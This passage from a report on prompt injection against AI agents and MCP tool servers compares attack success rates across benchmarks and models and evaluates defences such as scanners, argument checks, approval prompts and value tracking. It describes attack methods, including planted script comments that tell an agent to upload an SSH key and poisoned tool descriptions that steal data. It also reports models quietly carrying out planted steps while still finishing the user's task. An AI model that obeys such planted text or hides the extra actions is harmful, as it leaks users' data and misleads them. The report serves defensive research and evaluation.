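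The three goals may still be achievable, since an attack with a 0.1% chance per try would fail 200 times in a row about 82% of the time. The tries also weren't independent, because Shade refined its attacks as it went. But refinement should help the attacker, so it doesn't explain why the result fell short of 100%.

Safeguards that scan for planted instructions almost halved the attack success rate on the first attempt, to 9.7%, but were less effective against repeated attempts, with the rate reaching 57.1% after 200. Anthropic cautions that rates in real use would probably be lower because the planted text was always discoverable and the scenarios were simplified.

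These results do not show how a model would perform in tests with different attackers or numbers of attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 2.0% rate for the later Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts in another Gray Swan test. Opus 5 may well be much more resistant, but we cannot tell how much by comparing 2.0% with 78.6%.

### Attackers that adapt

Attacks on Opus 4.6 had a 0% success rate in a separate test of programming tasks, even after 200 tries. The graphical interface test, where the rate was 78.6%, used a stronger version of Shade, although VentureBeat describes the two results as the same attack in different settings. Against the original version, the rate for Opus 4.6 with extended thinking had also been 0% in the graphical interface. The model had not changed, so the increase reflects a better attacker.

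A fixed set of attacks cannot reveal whether a defence fails against new ones. Once the attacks are public, developers can train a model on them or build a filter that recognises their wording, but a real attacker can write different ones. Debenedetti and colleagues argued in 2024 that it is very easy to build a weak defence that stops any particular attack. They therefore designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add new attacks, including ones adapted to a particular defence.

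In an adaptive test, a language model usually writes the planted text and revises it over several rounds. Wang and colleagues allow up to 12 rounds in MetaPI and can give the attacker a description of the defence. In the consumer-app simulation, 22.9% to 35.4% of attacks succeeded against three defences whose developers had reported attack success rates near zero on AgentDojo. Against the undefended agent, 50% succeeded. The tasks also differed from AgentDojo's, so the stronger attacks may not explain the whole increase.

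An attacking model must be capable of writing attacks and must not refuse to write them. A GPT model that Wang and colleagues used as the attacker succeeded only 29% of the time, compared with at least 50% for three other models, because it often refused to write planted instructions. Hofer and colleagues likewise found that safety training could stop an attacking model from carrying out its task. In their tests, the search method also affected the success rate. A method that adjusts individual tokens using the model's internals succeeded against Qwen3-4B in 24.1% of trials, little more than half the rate for attacks written and revised by a language model.

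Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind used 16 attacking agents that shared notes and their best results (*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, 2026). The target agent had a task such as booking a tutoring session, and the attackers tried to make it call an unrelated tool, such as one that logs a health reading. The researchers chose mostly harmless goals so that a model could not pass just by recognising danger. An attack succeeded only if the target called the right tool with all the intended arguments, matching numbers exactly and text almost exactly.

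Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack for the first 150 tries when the attackers were weaker Gemini models. When the attackers were copies of Argon, it resisted in 87% of the 100 scenarios after 150 tries and in 66% after 320. According to Kurakin and colleagues, recent Gemini models have an attack success rate below 1% on attacks carried over from a public contest between human testers, a result that on its own would make the problem look almost solved.

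Attackers can also reuse what they learn in one scenario in the next. In attacks by Argon on the older Gemini 3.8 Flash, when the attackers began each scenario with no record of earlier successes, the model resisted in 35% of scenarios after 150 tries. When they could save the strategies that had worked, it resisted in only 5%. Tests that reset the attacker for each scenario may therefore underestimate the threat from someone who attacks the same product for months.

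No adaptive test can cover every attacker. A successful attack shows that an attack can work under the test's conditions, but a failed one may mean only that the attacker was weak or ran out of tries. The result is therefore hard to interpret unless the report states which model the attacker used, how many tries it had and what information it had about the defence.

### How many attacks are enough

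Small samples make it hard to compare defences. In Shaw's test, one of 43 attacks succeeded against the undefended GPT-5.6 Terra, and none succeeded with the most successful defence in place. The 95% confidence interval, a range of success rates reasonably compatible with the data, is 0.4% to 12.1% without the defence and 0% to 8.2% with it. The test is too small to show whether the defence helped.

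A test needs more attacks to detect a smaller difference. Shaw calculates that a test needs 62 attacks per setup for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 35%. By the same kind of calculation, detecting a fall from 2% to 1% would take about 2,300. Comparisons therefore become harder as models improve and the differences shrink. Running the same 43 attacks many times would measure the rate for those attacks more precisely, but would reveal little about attacks the researchers had not thought of.

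The Opus 4.6 result has the same limitation. If the test had 14 goals, each goal changes the rate by about seven percentage points, and the 95% interval around 78.6% runs from roughly 52% to 92%. The safeguards' apparent benefit after 200 tries, a drop from 78.6% to 57.1%, would then be a difference of three goals.

A larger sample doesn't correct a biased judge. If α is the true attack success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the average measured rate is

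Measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it labels as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it labels as successes. Suppose half of all attacks succeed against each of two models. If the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first model, the measured success rate is 60%. If it has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the second, the measured rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, but their measured rates differ by 14 percentage points even though they are equally vulnerable. Running more attacks would not remove this difference.

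## How recent models compare

No single test covers all the leading models of late 2026. The two broadest comparisons are INFUSE, a benchmark from Vanderbilt University that covers 19 models, and a benchmark from Gray Swan whose results appear in Anthropic's system cards. Both plant instructions in material that an agent reads during a task, and neither tests poisoned tool descriptions.

### Nineteen models at a command line

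*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 40 programming and system administration tasks, such as fixing errors, organising files and deploying software. Their only tool ran one command per turn inside an isolated container. A command can read a key, change a file or send data to another computer, so this tool alone gives an agent every kind of privilege.

The benchmark has 56 attacks designed to steal data, tamper with it, gain extra privileges, disable safeguards or introduce untrusted software. The researchers planted the attack instructions in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. In one example, a script comment contains an instruction for the agent to upload a private SSH key. They ran each suitable pairing of task and attack once on each model, with no defence in place, for a total of 26,220 runs.

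Nguyen and colleagues scored each run in two ways. GPT-4o-mini read the record and judged whether the planted text had influenced the agent's actions, and a program checked for concrete traces such as altered credentials. The average attack success rate across the models was 19.6% according to GPT-4o-mini and 15.4% according to the program. The last two columns of the table show how often the agent completed the user's task, also according to GPT-4o-mini.

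| Model | Attack runs | Success, model judge | Success, fixed checks | Task done, no attack | Task done, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,962 | 29.9% | 16.2% | 17.5% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,850 | 22.0% | 13.9% | 45.0% | 36.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1,977 | 18.7% | 11.8% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1,622 | 13.8% | 9.8% | 72.5% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 814 | 10.4% | 6.9% | 65.0% | 49.8% |
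| Qwen2.5 14B | 1,960 | 20.9% | 14.6% | 72.5% | 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1,691 | 25.7% | 18.4% | 67.5% | 63.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,599 | 16.8% | 7.5% | 17.5% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1,832 | 33.8% | 27.1% | 77.5% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1,599 | 8.4% | 5.6% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1,599 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,599 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 92.5% | 87.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 519 | 18.5% | 9.8% | not measured | 24.7% |
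| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,800 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 75.0% | 52.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,599 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 62.5% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 799 | 23.2% | 18.5% | 60.0% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 706 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 67.5% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 94 | 20.2% | 16.0% | 32.5% | 18.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 599 | 41.9% | 36.2% | 92.5% | 69.3% |

The lowest figure in the table, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is misleading. A spending limit cut many of the model's runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading the figure as resistance. The fixed checks found traces of a successful attack in 11.4% of the same runs.

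The judge is also unreliable. Its agreement with human reviewers was 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it tended to miss successful attacks. A committee of three models scored 0.92. Differences of a few percentage points between models therefore mean little, especially where the number of runs differs. Gemini 3 Flash Preview had a success rate of 20.2% in its 94 runs but 53.0% on a set of 20 attacks used for another comparison.

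More capable models were not reliably safer. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, correlated only weakly with the attack success rate (−0.28). Llama 3.2 3B completed few of the user's tasks but still followed planted instructions in 29.9% of runs. No model explicitly refused in more than 1.0% of runs.

### GPT-5's extra work

GPT-5 followed the planted instructions in about a quarter of its runs by either measure, and it completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs. Nguyen and colleagues conclude from the records that GPT-5 often treated a planted instruction as a legitimate prerequisite and carried it out alongside the requested work. For example, an extra configuration step in a deployment task looks much like the steps around it.

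This combination is bad for the user, who receives finished work and has no obvious reason to check how the agent did it. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the opposite problem. Attacks succeeded in only 8.4% of its runs, but its task completion fell from 75.0% to 52.6%, so an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the work would often have succeeded.

### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan holds public contests in which people try to take over agents that run on leading models by planting text for them to read. It built a benchmark of such attacks with several AI developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The version in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and operating a computer through its graphical interface. Its 1,130 attacks had worked well across several models,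 and they aim to cause irreversible harm, such as leaked data, deleted files or unintended payments.

Five weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 used a larger version with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The table gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The attacks in both versions are fixed and do not adapt to the model. The Claude models ran without protections specific to prompt injection, while other developers' models ran through their public services, which may include such protections. An empty cell means the card's text gives no figure.

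| Model | 28 scenarios (July 2026) | 37 scenarios (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | |
| Claude Fable 5 | | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | |

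Attack success rates differ widely between developers. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, succeeded 3.1% of the time, which is higher than the success rate against Opus 5 over 15 attempts. In September, most of the models from other developers had rates between 24% and 53%.

Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, but Gray Swan ran the September tests, and any hidden protections would have favoured the competitors. The choice of attacks matters more, because a model that contestants attacked directly does worse on a benchmark that includes attacks made for it. Anthropic therefore does not treat Gemini 3.1 Pro's July score as comparable, and it left such models out in September.

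The difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is less certain than the difference between developers. If the 28 scenarios count equally, each accounts for about 3.6 percentage points, so a single scenario could explain the whole drop from 5.5% to 2.0%.

### Coding, computer use and browsing

Anthropic ran three more tests on Opus 5 in which the attacker had more freedom or more tries. In the coding and computer use tests, the attacker was Shade, Gray Swan's automated system, which had 200 attempts at each scenario. In the browsing test, the attackers were professional testers, who had 10 attempts. The table gives the share of all attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one did. All the models used extended thinking and had no added safeguards.

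| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (40 scenarios) | 7.03% (23) | 0.56% (13) | 0.31% (7) | 0.45% (8) |
| Computer use (14 scenarios) | 7.14% (7) | 0.54% (1) | 2.25% (4) | 0.82% (4) |
| Browsing (129 scenarios) | 31.5% (81) | 3.70% (11) | 0.93% (9) | 29.7% (71) |

No model did best in every test. Sonnet 5, a smaller and cheaper model than Opus 5, was the most resistant in coding and browsing but less so in computer use. Mythos 5 was close to Opus 5 in coding, in computer use and on the Gray Swan benchmark, but browser attacks succeeded about eight times as often against it as against Opus 5.

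These figures exclude the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. With software that checks tool results for planted instructions, the coding rate fell to 2.09% for Opus 4.8 and 0.18% for Opus 5. In the browser test with auto mode, which also checks outgoing tool calls, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded, and attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in one scenario out of 129.

### When another model answers

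Fable 5 looks much more vulnerable to attacks in coding than these figures suggest. In the September card, Shade succeeded in 9.70% of attempts against it, and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Yet Mythos 5, which is the same model with different safeguards, had a rate of 0.45% in July.

The difference comes from a separate safeguard, a filter for potentially dangerous cybersecurity content. When the filter detects such content, the service can pass the request to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic left the filter on in the September tests, and Opus 4.8 answered 99% of the requests meant for Fable 5, so the published rate almost entirely reflects Opus 4.8. A change in the attacker is an unlikely explanation, because Sonnet 5, whose requests were never passed to another model in this test, scored about 0.3% in both July and September.

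The filter meant to stop people from misusing the strong model also switches users of the product to the fallback model, which is easier to mislead. The 9.70% is therefore a realistic figure for the service without its injection safeguards. With the check on tool results turned on, the rate fell to 2.42%.

Fable 5.1 has the same arrangement. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of Fable 5.1's coding requests, and Shade succeeded in 9.26% of attempts overall but in none of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter had removed the requests that looked most like cyberattacks, so those 369 are not a random sample. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the November models Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are also a single model with different safeguards, so a score for one may not hold for the other.

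### Resisting planted text and refusing the user

A model can become much harder to mislead without becoming any more likely to refuse a harmful user. Anthropic gave its models 61 malicious requests in Claude Code, such as requests for malware, and ran each ten times without added safeguards. Opus 4.8 refused 89.42% of the time and Opus 5 refused 89.00%. Shade's success rate in coding fell from 7.03% against Opus 4.8 to 0.56% against Opus 5.

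A model that refuses more malicious tasks can still be less resistant to attacks. Without safeguards, Opus 5 refused 93.75% of 112 malicious computer-use tasks, and Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71%. But Fable 5.1, which is the same model as Mythos 5.1, was more resistant than Opus 5 on the September version of the Gray Swan benchmark.

Opus 5.5 shows the clearest split between resisting prompt injection and refusing malicious requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, released on 22 September, reports that it matched or outperformed Opus 5 in every prompt injection test. In tests of malicious requests to agents, run without the safeguards used in production, it refused less often than any other model compared. It also helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than the others, which suggests that its greater willingness to help with security work also led it to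 refuse fewer malicious requests. The *System Card* also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions, so a good average result on prompt injection tests does not rule out a specific weakness.

The split makes sense because a model has to recognise who has authority to resist planted text, but has to recognise harm to refuse a user. Training a model to give the user's words more weight than a document's can improve its resistance to planted text without affecting its ability to refuse harmful requests from users.

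Which property matters more depends on who can instruct the agent. A personal assistant that reads its owner's email mainly needs to resist instructions in strangers' messages, whereas an agent that anyone may instruct also needs to refuse harmful requests. A single "safety score" would hide how well a model does on each.

### OpenAI, Google and the open models

Developers disclose very different amounts about their models. Early in 2026, VentureBeat compared the documents for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. OpenAI gave benchmark scores for prompt injection but did not break them down by type of agent or show the effect of repeated attempts. Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant than its predecessors but gave no absolute success rates. The figures for Anthropic's models are more detailed partly because the company publishes more.

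The newest OpenAI models in the comparisons above are GPT-5.4 in INFUSE and GPT-5.6 in the July Gray Swan results. Neither is a reliable guide to the GPT-6 series, because resistance can change considerably with a single new version.

The closest figure for Gemini 4 comes from an adaptive test by Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in which copies of Gemini 4 Argon attacked Argon itself and succeeded in 34% of scenarios within 320 attempts. This result doesn't show that Gemini has become less safe since Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose figure was 9.2%, because Gray Swan tested Flash with fixed attacks and only 15 attempts.

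INFUSE is the only one of these comparisons with several open models, whose weights anyone can download. Averaging its results by group gives an attack success rate of 20.2% for the seven open models and 19.2% for the twelve closed ones, according to the judge. On the fixed checks, the open models did better, with attacks succeeding 13.1% of the time compared with 16.8% for the closed models. But the open models were also less capable. With no attack, they passed an average of 25% of the programmed tests of the user's task, compared with about 43% for the closed models, so some of their apparent safety may come from failing to finish what the attacker wanted.

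Those open models have 3 to 32 billion parameters and come from older generations than the leading open models of late 2026, so they don't show how the best open models compare with the best closed ones. Gray Swan's September comparison includes Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, but not on computer use. That omission matters because Fable 5.1 did worst on computer use, with a rate of 4.1% within 15 attempts, against 0.3% in coding and zero in tool use.

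### The same two models in reverse order

Two good tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. Hofer and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded in 45.2% of trials against Qwen3-4B and about 5% against GPT-5. In INFUSE, attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5 as against Qwen3-4B. Hofer and colleagues refined their attacks by trial and error on everyday tasks such as email and banking, whereas INFUSE used fixed attacks in command-line work, where a planted step can look like part of the job. A model may handle one kind of text well and the other badly, so an average of the two scores would not show how it performs on either.

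A model's score can change between versions of the same benchmark. The rate for Opus 5 rose from 2.0% to 4.8% between the two versions of Gray Swan's test, though the model was unchanged. The second version had nine more scenarios and about 670 more attacks, and the service could now hand requests to Opus 4.8.

A mistake in the settings can also change a score. Gray Swan found that tests of Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking" had left thinking on. In September runs with the corrected settings, Shade's success rate in computer use against Opus 5 without thinking was 3.57%, compared with the 0.39% Anthropic published in July. Those runs also included the fallback to other models, so the correction may not explain the whole increase.

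The software around the model also affects whether an attack succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 attacks that had succeeded in INFUSE, using the same models and tasks in Claude Code or in Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent. Only 102 (22.4%) worked again. Part of this drop may be chance, because a model does not respond the same way every time and the researchers repeated only attacks that had already succeeded. Still, the success rate in INFUSE's simple command-line agent is a poor estimate of the rate in a finished product.

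The developer's instructions can have a similar effect. On a set of tasks and attacks to which agents were especially vulnerable, a prompt that explicitly warned about planted instructions reduced the average attack success rate across five models from 58.2% to 14.3%. The same prompt raised task completion by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and lowered it by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B. If one model had such a warning and another did not, comparing them would mostly measure the warning's effect.

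### Progress on the same test

Comparisons between successive models are easiest to trust when the models face the same attacks under the same conditions. In such comparisons, Anthropic's models have improved. Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on the Gray Swan benchmark and in coding, computer use and browsing, and the four results together are much stronger evidence than any one alone. Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. In computer use without injection safeguards, the attack success rate over 200 attempts per scenario fell from 2.50% for Fable 5 to 0.07% for Fable 5.1. The two were nearly equal in coding because Opus 4.8 answered in place of both.

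Published statements also report improvements in several other Claude models. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 was more robust than Sonnet 4.6, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Opus 5.5 as more resistant than Opus 5. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a similar gain for Claude Haiku 5.5.

OpenAI's record is mixed. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the attack success rate in INFUSE fell by about half according to the judge but only by about a quarter according to the fixed checks. Both models had 1,599 runs and completed the same share of tasks when not under attack, so a loss of ability doesn't explain the fall. But the Gray Swan rate barely changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models from other companies have sometimes done worse than older ones, as Mistral's did in Shaikh and Montaruli's test of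 poisoned tool descriptions.

An otherwise fair comparison between successive models can exaggerate progress if the attacks were built for the older one. Gray Swan trained the Shade attacker for coding on earlier Claude models and then used it unchanged on the newest. The September browser attacks came from tests on Opus 4.7. A newer model may resist these attacks partly because it lacks the weaknesses they exploit, and it may have other weaknesses that nobody has looked for yet.

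Gray Swan has since trained a stronger coding attacker, for longer and on more varied attacks. With 200 attempts at each of the same 40 scenarios and no injection safeguards, it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on Opus 5, 86.87% on Fable 5, 56.87% on Fable 5.1 and 19.47% on Sonnet 5, all with thinking on. Opus 4.8 again answered some of the requests in place of the model being tested, including every one in which an attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded, but attacks also succeeded against Opus 5 and Fable 5 themselves. Anthropic considers this attacker to have a large advantage over a real one because it trained on the test scenarios. With the check on tool results turned on, the rate for Opus 5 fell to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

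## Restrictions placed outside the model

A limit on which folders a server can open works equally well whether or not the model has been misled, because the server applies it independently of the model. Restrictions like this can take effect before the host connects to a server, as it connects, or when the model calls a tool. They can also block legitimate work.

### Scanning a server's abilities

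McpSafetyScanner, from Radosevich and Halloran's audit, takes the host's configuration file and works in three stages:

1. A "hacker" agent retrieves the servers' tools, resources and prompts and works out how an attacker could misuse them.
2. A "security auditor" agent searches the web, research papers and the forum Hacker News for similar weaknesses and proposes a remedy for each one.
3. A "supervisor" agent combines the findings into a report.

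The report's recommendations for the audit's own configuration were to restrict the folders in which the Filesystem server could write, tighten the permissions on the list of accepted SSH keys, and keep secrets out of environment variables. These steps would have blocked the audit's main attacks. But Radosevich and Halloran ran the scanner only on the servers they had already attacked, and gave no detection or false alarm rates. The scanner also consists of language models that read text from an unfamiliar server, so a poisoned description might mislead it too.

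### Scanning tool descriptions

A simpler scanner searches tool descriptions for hidden instructions without a language model. Shaikh and Montaruli built one that flags encoded text, descriptions longer than 500 characters, and commands followed by a tool's name or a web address. They ran it on their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 ordinary descriptions from ten public servers.

The scanner rejected 20 of the 45 attacks (44.4%) and wrongly flagged nine of the ordinary descriptions (7.2%). The check for commands caught all 20 attacks by itself, and the other two checks added only three false alarms. Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that mentioned another tool for a good reason, such as recommending it for a different kind of file. If each description had an independent 7.2% chance of a false alarm, a legitimate server with ten tools would have a 53% chance of at least one.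 A host that rejected every flagged server would therefore reject many legitimate ones.

The share of attacks a scanner catches is also a poor measure of its protection. Some of the missed attacks used invisible characters, which never worked on any model in 209 trials. Others used the false compliance rules in Chinese or German, which were among the most effective attacks in the study. Shaikh and Montaruli also mention MindGuard, a detector that examines how the model distributes its attention over the context. Its developers report a precision of 94% to 99%, meaning that nearly all its warnings are correct. However, it needs access to the model's internals, which commercial services do not offer.

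### Detecting changed descriptions

Shaikh and Montaruli propose that the host store a hash of each tool's description and schema so it can detect changes made after installation. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the text changes. Whenever the host fetches the tool list again, it computes new hashes and warns the user about any that differ.

The host has to keep the hashes between sessions. All 12 frameworks in the study request the tool list at most once per session. The malicious server in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp attack changed its description only on its second launch, so a comparison within a single session would have missed the change.

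The study did not test this defence. The hash would reliably detect a change to the stored text, but it would not show whether the change was malicious, and honest developers also rewrite descriptions. If warnings were frequent, users could start accepting them without reading them. Scanning the new text as well would help, although the scan would still miss many carefully worded attacks.

### What agent frameworks add

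Shaikh and Montaruli also read the frameworks' code and found that none checks descriptions before passing them to the model. For comparison, they ran the attacks directly through OpenAI's API, without a framework, and they count this setup as one of the 12.

| Framework | Attack success rate | Likely reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| AG2 | 4.6% | Rarely completes calls that send data out |
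| Pydantic AI | 16.6% | Refuses to load two tools with the same name |
| Eight frameworks and the bare interface | 23.4% to 26.1% | No restriction with a clear effect |
| smolagents | 34.4% | Presents tools to the model as program code |

The rate without a framework was 25.3%, so eight of the frameworks made almost no difference on average. They did affect some individual models, such as Llama 4 Maverick, whose rate varied by 36.5 percentage points depending on which of these frameworks, if any, was used.

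Pydantic AI's rule about names blocked 14 scenarios in which the malicious server reused a legitimate tool's name, before any model saw the description. Excluding the 250 trials of those scenarios, attacks succeeded 25.0% of the time, about the same as in the other frameworks. The rule therefore stops attacks that reuse a name but has no apparent effect on the rest.

AG2's low rate is harder to interpret. The models still produced the malicious calls, but AG2 seldom carried them out. It may block useful messages just as often, but Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often the agents completed legitimate tasks. They advise against treating AG2 as a secure choice.

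### Limits at connection

Least privilege is the principle of giving a program only the access it needs. In the 2025 audit, four of the Filesystem server's ten tools change files or folders. Without these four, Claude could not have used the server to add the attacker's SSH key or plant a backdoor, but it could still have read keys from files and sent them over Slack. Removing the four tools also prevents legitimate uses, such as saving a note.

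A server can limit which tools are available before the model chooses one. The July 2026 Model Context Protocol rules allow a server to list only the tools that the user's credential permits. The server would then never list a write tool for an agent with a read-only credential, and it could still reject the call if the model guessed the tool's name.

Credentials need their own limits. *Security Considerations*, in the draft Model Context Protocol specification, requires a server to reject access tokens that were not issued for it. A thief therefore cannot use one server's token to enter another server that follows the rule. However, the rule does not stop a misled agent from calling the right server with the right token. It also would not have protected the OpenAI key in the audit's environment variables, because that key was for a service outside the protocol.

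Blocking most internet connections does not stop an agent from sending private data to a malicious server whose tools it uses. In 1,067 of Shaikh and Montaruli's 2,113 successful attacks, the agent put the attacker's address in a call to one of the malicious server's own tools. The server receives the arguments of every such call, so any private data in them has already reached the attacker. To prevent this, the host would have to check the arguments or keep private data away from agents that use the server.

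Giving a model fewer tools for each task should reduce the harm it can do if misled, but there is little direct evidence of how well this works. Shaw's test of this defence was too small to establish a benefit.

### Checking arguments

Many tasks need a privileged tool, but the server or the host can still restrict its arguments. An email server that accepts only recipients on an approved list will reject an attacker's address, however persuasive the planted text was. Someone has to maintain the list, though, and the agent cannot write to a new customer until that person adds the address.

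*MCP Pitfall Lab* (April 2026) tested this approach on three deliberately insecure servers. The researchers removed instructions about what the agent should do from the tool descriptions, added lists of permitted values and checks on sensitive arguments, and made the servers record each call. This took an average of 27 lines of code per server and cleared all 29 problems that their code scanner had found. The effect on attacks was less consistent:

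| Workflow | Lines added | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 32 | 33.3% | 0% |
| Documents | 15 | 8.3% | 25.0% |
| Cryptocurrency | 35 | 75.0% | 50.0% |

The researchers attribute the increase in successful attacks in the document workflow to changes in the agent's behaviour that a code scanner cannot detect. Chance may also have contributed. The percentages are consistent with 36 runs of each version, which would mean successful attacks rose from three to nine. Half of the attacks on the improved cryptocurrency server still succeeded, so its checks evidently did not cover every harmful action.

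A clean scan is therefore weak evidence of security, especially when the same researchers designed both the scan and the repairs. A second check, which also examined descriptions and schemas, found 27 problems before the repairs and 16 after. However, nine of that check's 21 positive classifications were wrong.

A smaller experiment shows that checking arguments can block an attack while still letting the agent do its task. An image attached to a messaging task contained an attacker's destination. With the original server, the agent sent the message there in all five runs. With the improved server, it sent a message every time, but never to the attacker's destination. This experiment and the tests of the three workflows appear to have used GPT-4.1-mini, an older model that was easier to mislead than the best current models.

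### Seven hosts and four poisoned tools

The host can also ask a person to approve the call. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares how seven hosts handled four kinds of tool poisoning and examines approval prompts among other features. The tests took place in November 2025, and the results appeared in March 2026.

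The first attack was meant to make the agent read secret files and pass their contents to a tool that adds numbers. The second was meant to make a logging tool run before every other tool and record the user's requests. The third was meant to make the agent show a link that hid its real destination, and the fourth was meant to make it download and run a script. "Partial" means that the attack worked only to some extent or that the user could have noticed it.

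| Host | Secret files | Logging | Hidden link | Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Blocked | Partial | Blocked | Blocked |
| Cursor | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Cline | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeded |
| Continue | Blocked | Blocked | Partial | Blocked |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Claude Code | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
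| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Blocked | Partial |

Huang and colleagues name Claude Desktop and Cline as the most secure hosts, but Cline ran the attacker's script, while Continue, Gemini CLI and Claude Code did not. Cline and Cursor refused addresses with obviously suspicious names, such as attacker.com, but accepted ordinary-looking ones. They also ran the script only when explicitly instructed to, so this result may be less informative about tool poisoning than the others.

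Many of the blocked attacks are not evidence for restrictions outside the model. In Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue, the theft of secret files failed because the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused. Claude Desktop did not check tool descriptions. Huang and colleagues credit Cline with software that recognises attack patterns, but the warning they quote could equally have come from the model. By contrast, they attribute the blocked link in Gemini CLI and Claude Code to the terminal, which could not display link text that hid the address.

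The comparison also cannot support the researchers' claim that the choice of host matters more than the choice of model. Cursor, the only host in which every attack succeeded, used a default selection of several models, while most of the others used Sonnet 4.5, so its results may reflect the model, the host or both. Shaikh and Montaruli's study ran the same models in every framework and found much larger differences between models. But it tested frameworks for developers, not finished applications, which can add approval prompts and other protections.

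Those approval prompts could still hide stolen data, as Cursor's prompts had earlier in 2025. In Claude Desktop and Cline, users had to scroll sideways to see long arguments in full. A better layout would fix this, but people would still approve dangerous calls, as most testers did in Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code.

### Tracking where a value came from

A list of approved recipients does not help when an agent has to write to someone new. The host can instead check where the address came from. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's latest message and email the summary to Priya, a colleague. The message contains a hidden instruction to send the summary to an outsider. A host that tracks values could handle the task as follows:

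1. Before any tool runs, a planning model reads only the user's request and writes the steps: fetch the message, summarise it and email the summary to Priya.
2. The host fetches the message and labels its text as coming from an outsider.
3. A second model, which has no tools, writes the summary. The hidden instruction may affect the wording, but this model cannot make a tool call.
4. The summary inherits the outsider label. Priya's address, which the host takes from the user's contacts, does not.
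5. Before running `send_email`, ordinary software applies a rule that the body may contain an outsider's text but the recipient may not come from it.

Even an attacker who completely misleads the second model cannot choose the recipient, because the planning model never reads the message and the rule does not depend on either model's judgment. The attacker may still be able to put a false statement in the summary.

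This protection has drawbacks. If the supplier asks for a reply to a new address, the agent has to consult the user, even if the request is honest. The agent also cannot follow a setup guide if it has to read the guide to learn the steps. Someone has to write a rule for each privileged tool, and a rule that is too loose leaves the tool open to misuse. Shaikh and Montaruli point to recent work on related designs that restrict an agent's permissions as it combines tools, but note that nobody has built one specifically for MCP.

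A cruder but easier method labels the whole conversation instead of tracking each value. A March post on tool annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026) quotes a proposal to block any action that could send data out, or require approval for it, once the agent has read untrusted content. The host would need to know which tools read private data, which bring in outsiders' text and which can send data. Several proposed additions to the protocol would label tools with this information. However, opening a single web page could make every later message require approval. The method also depends on accurate tool labels, which the developer of a malicious server has no reason to provide.

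### What the July 2026 revision changed

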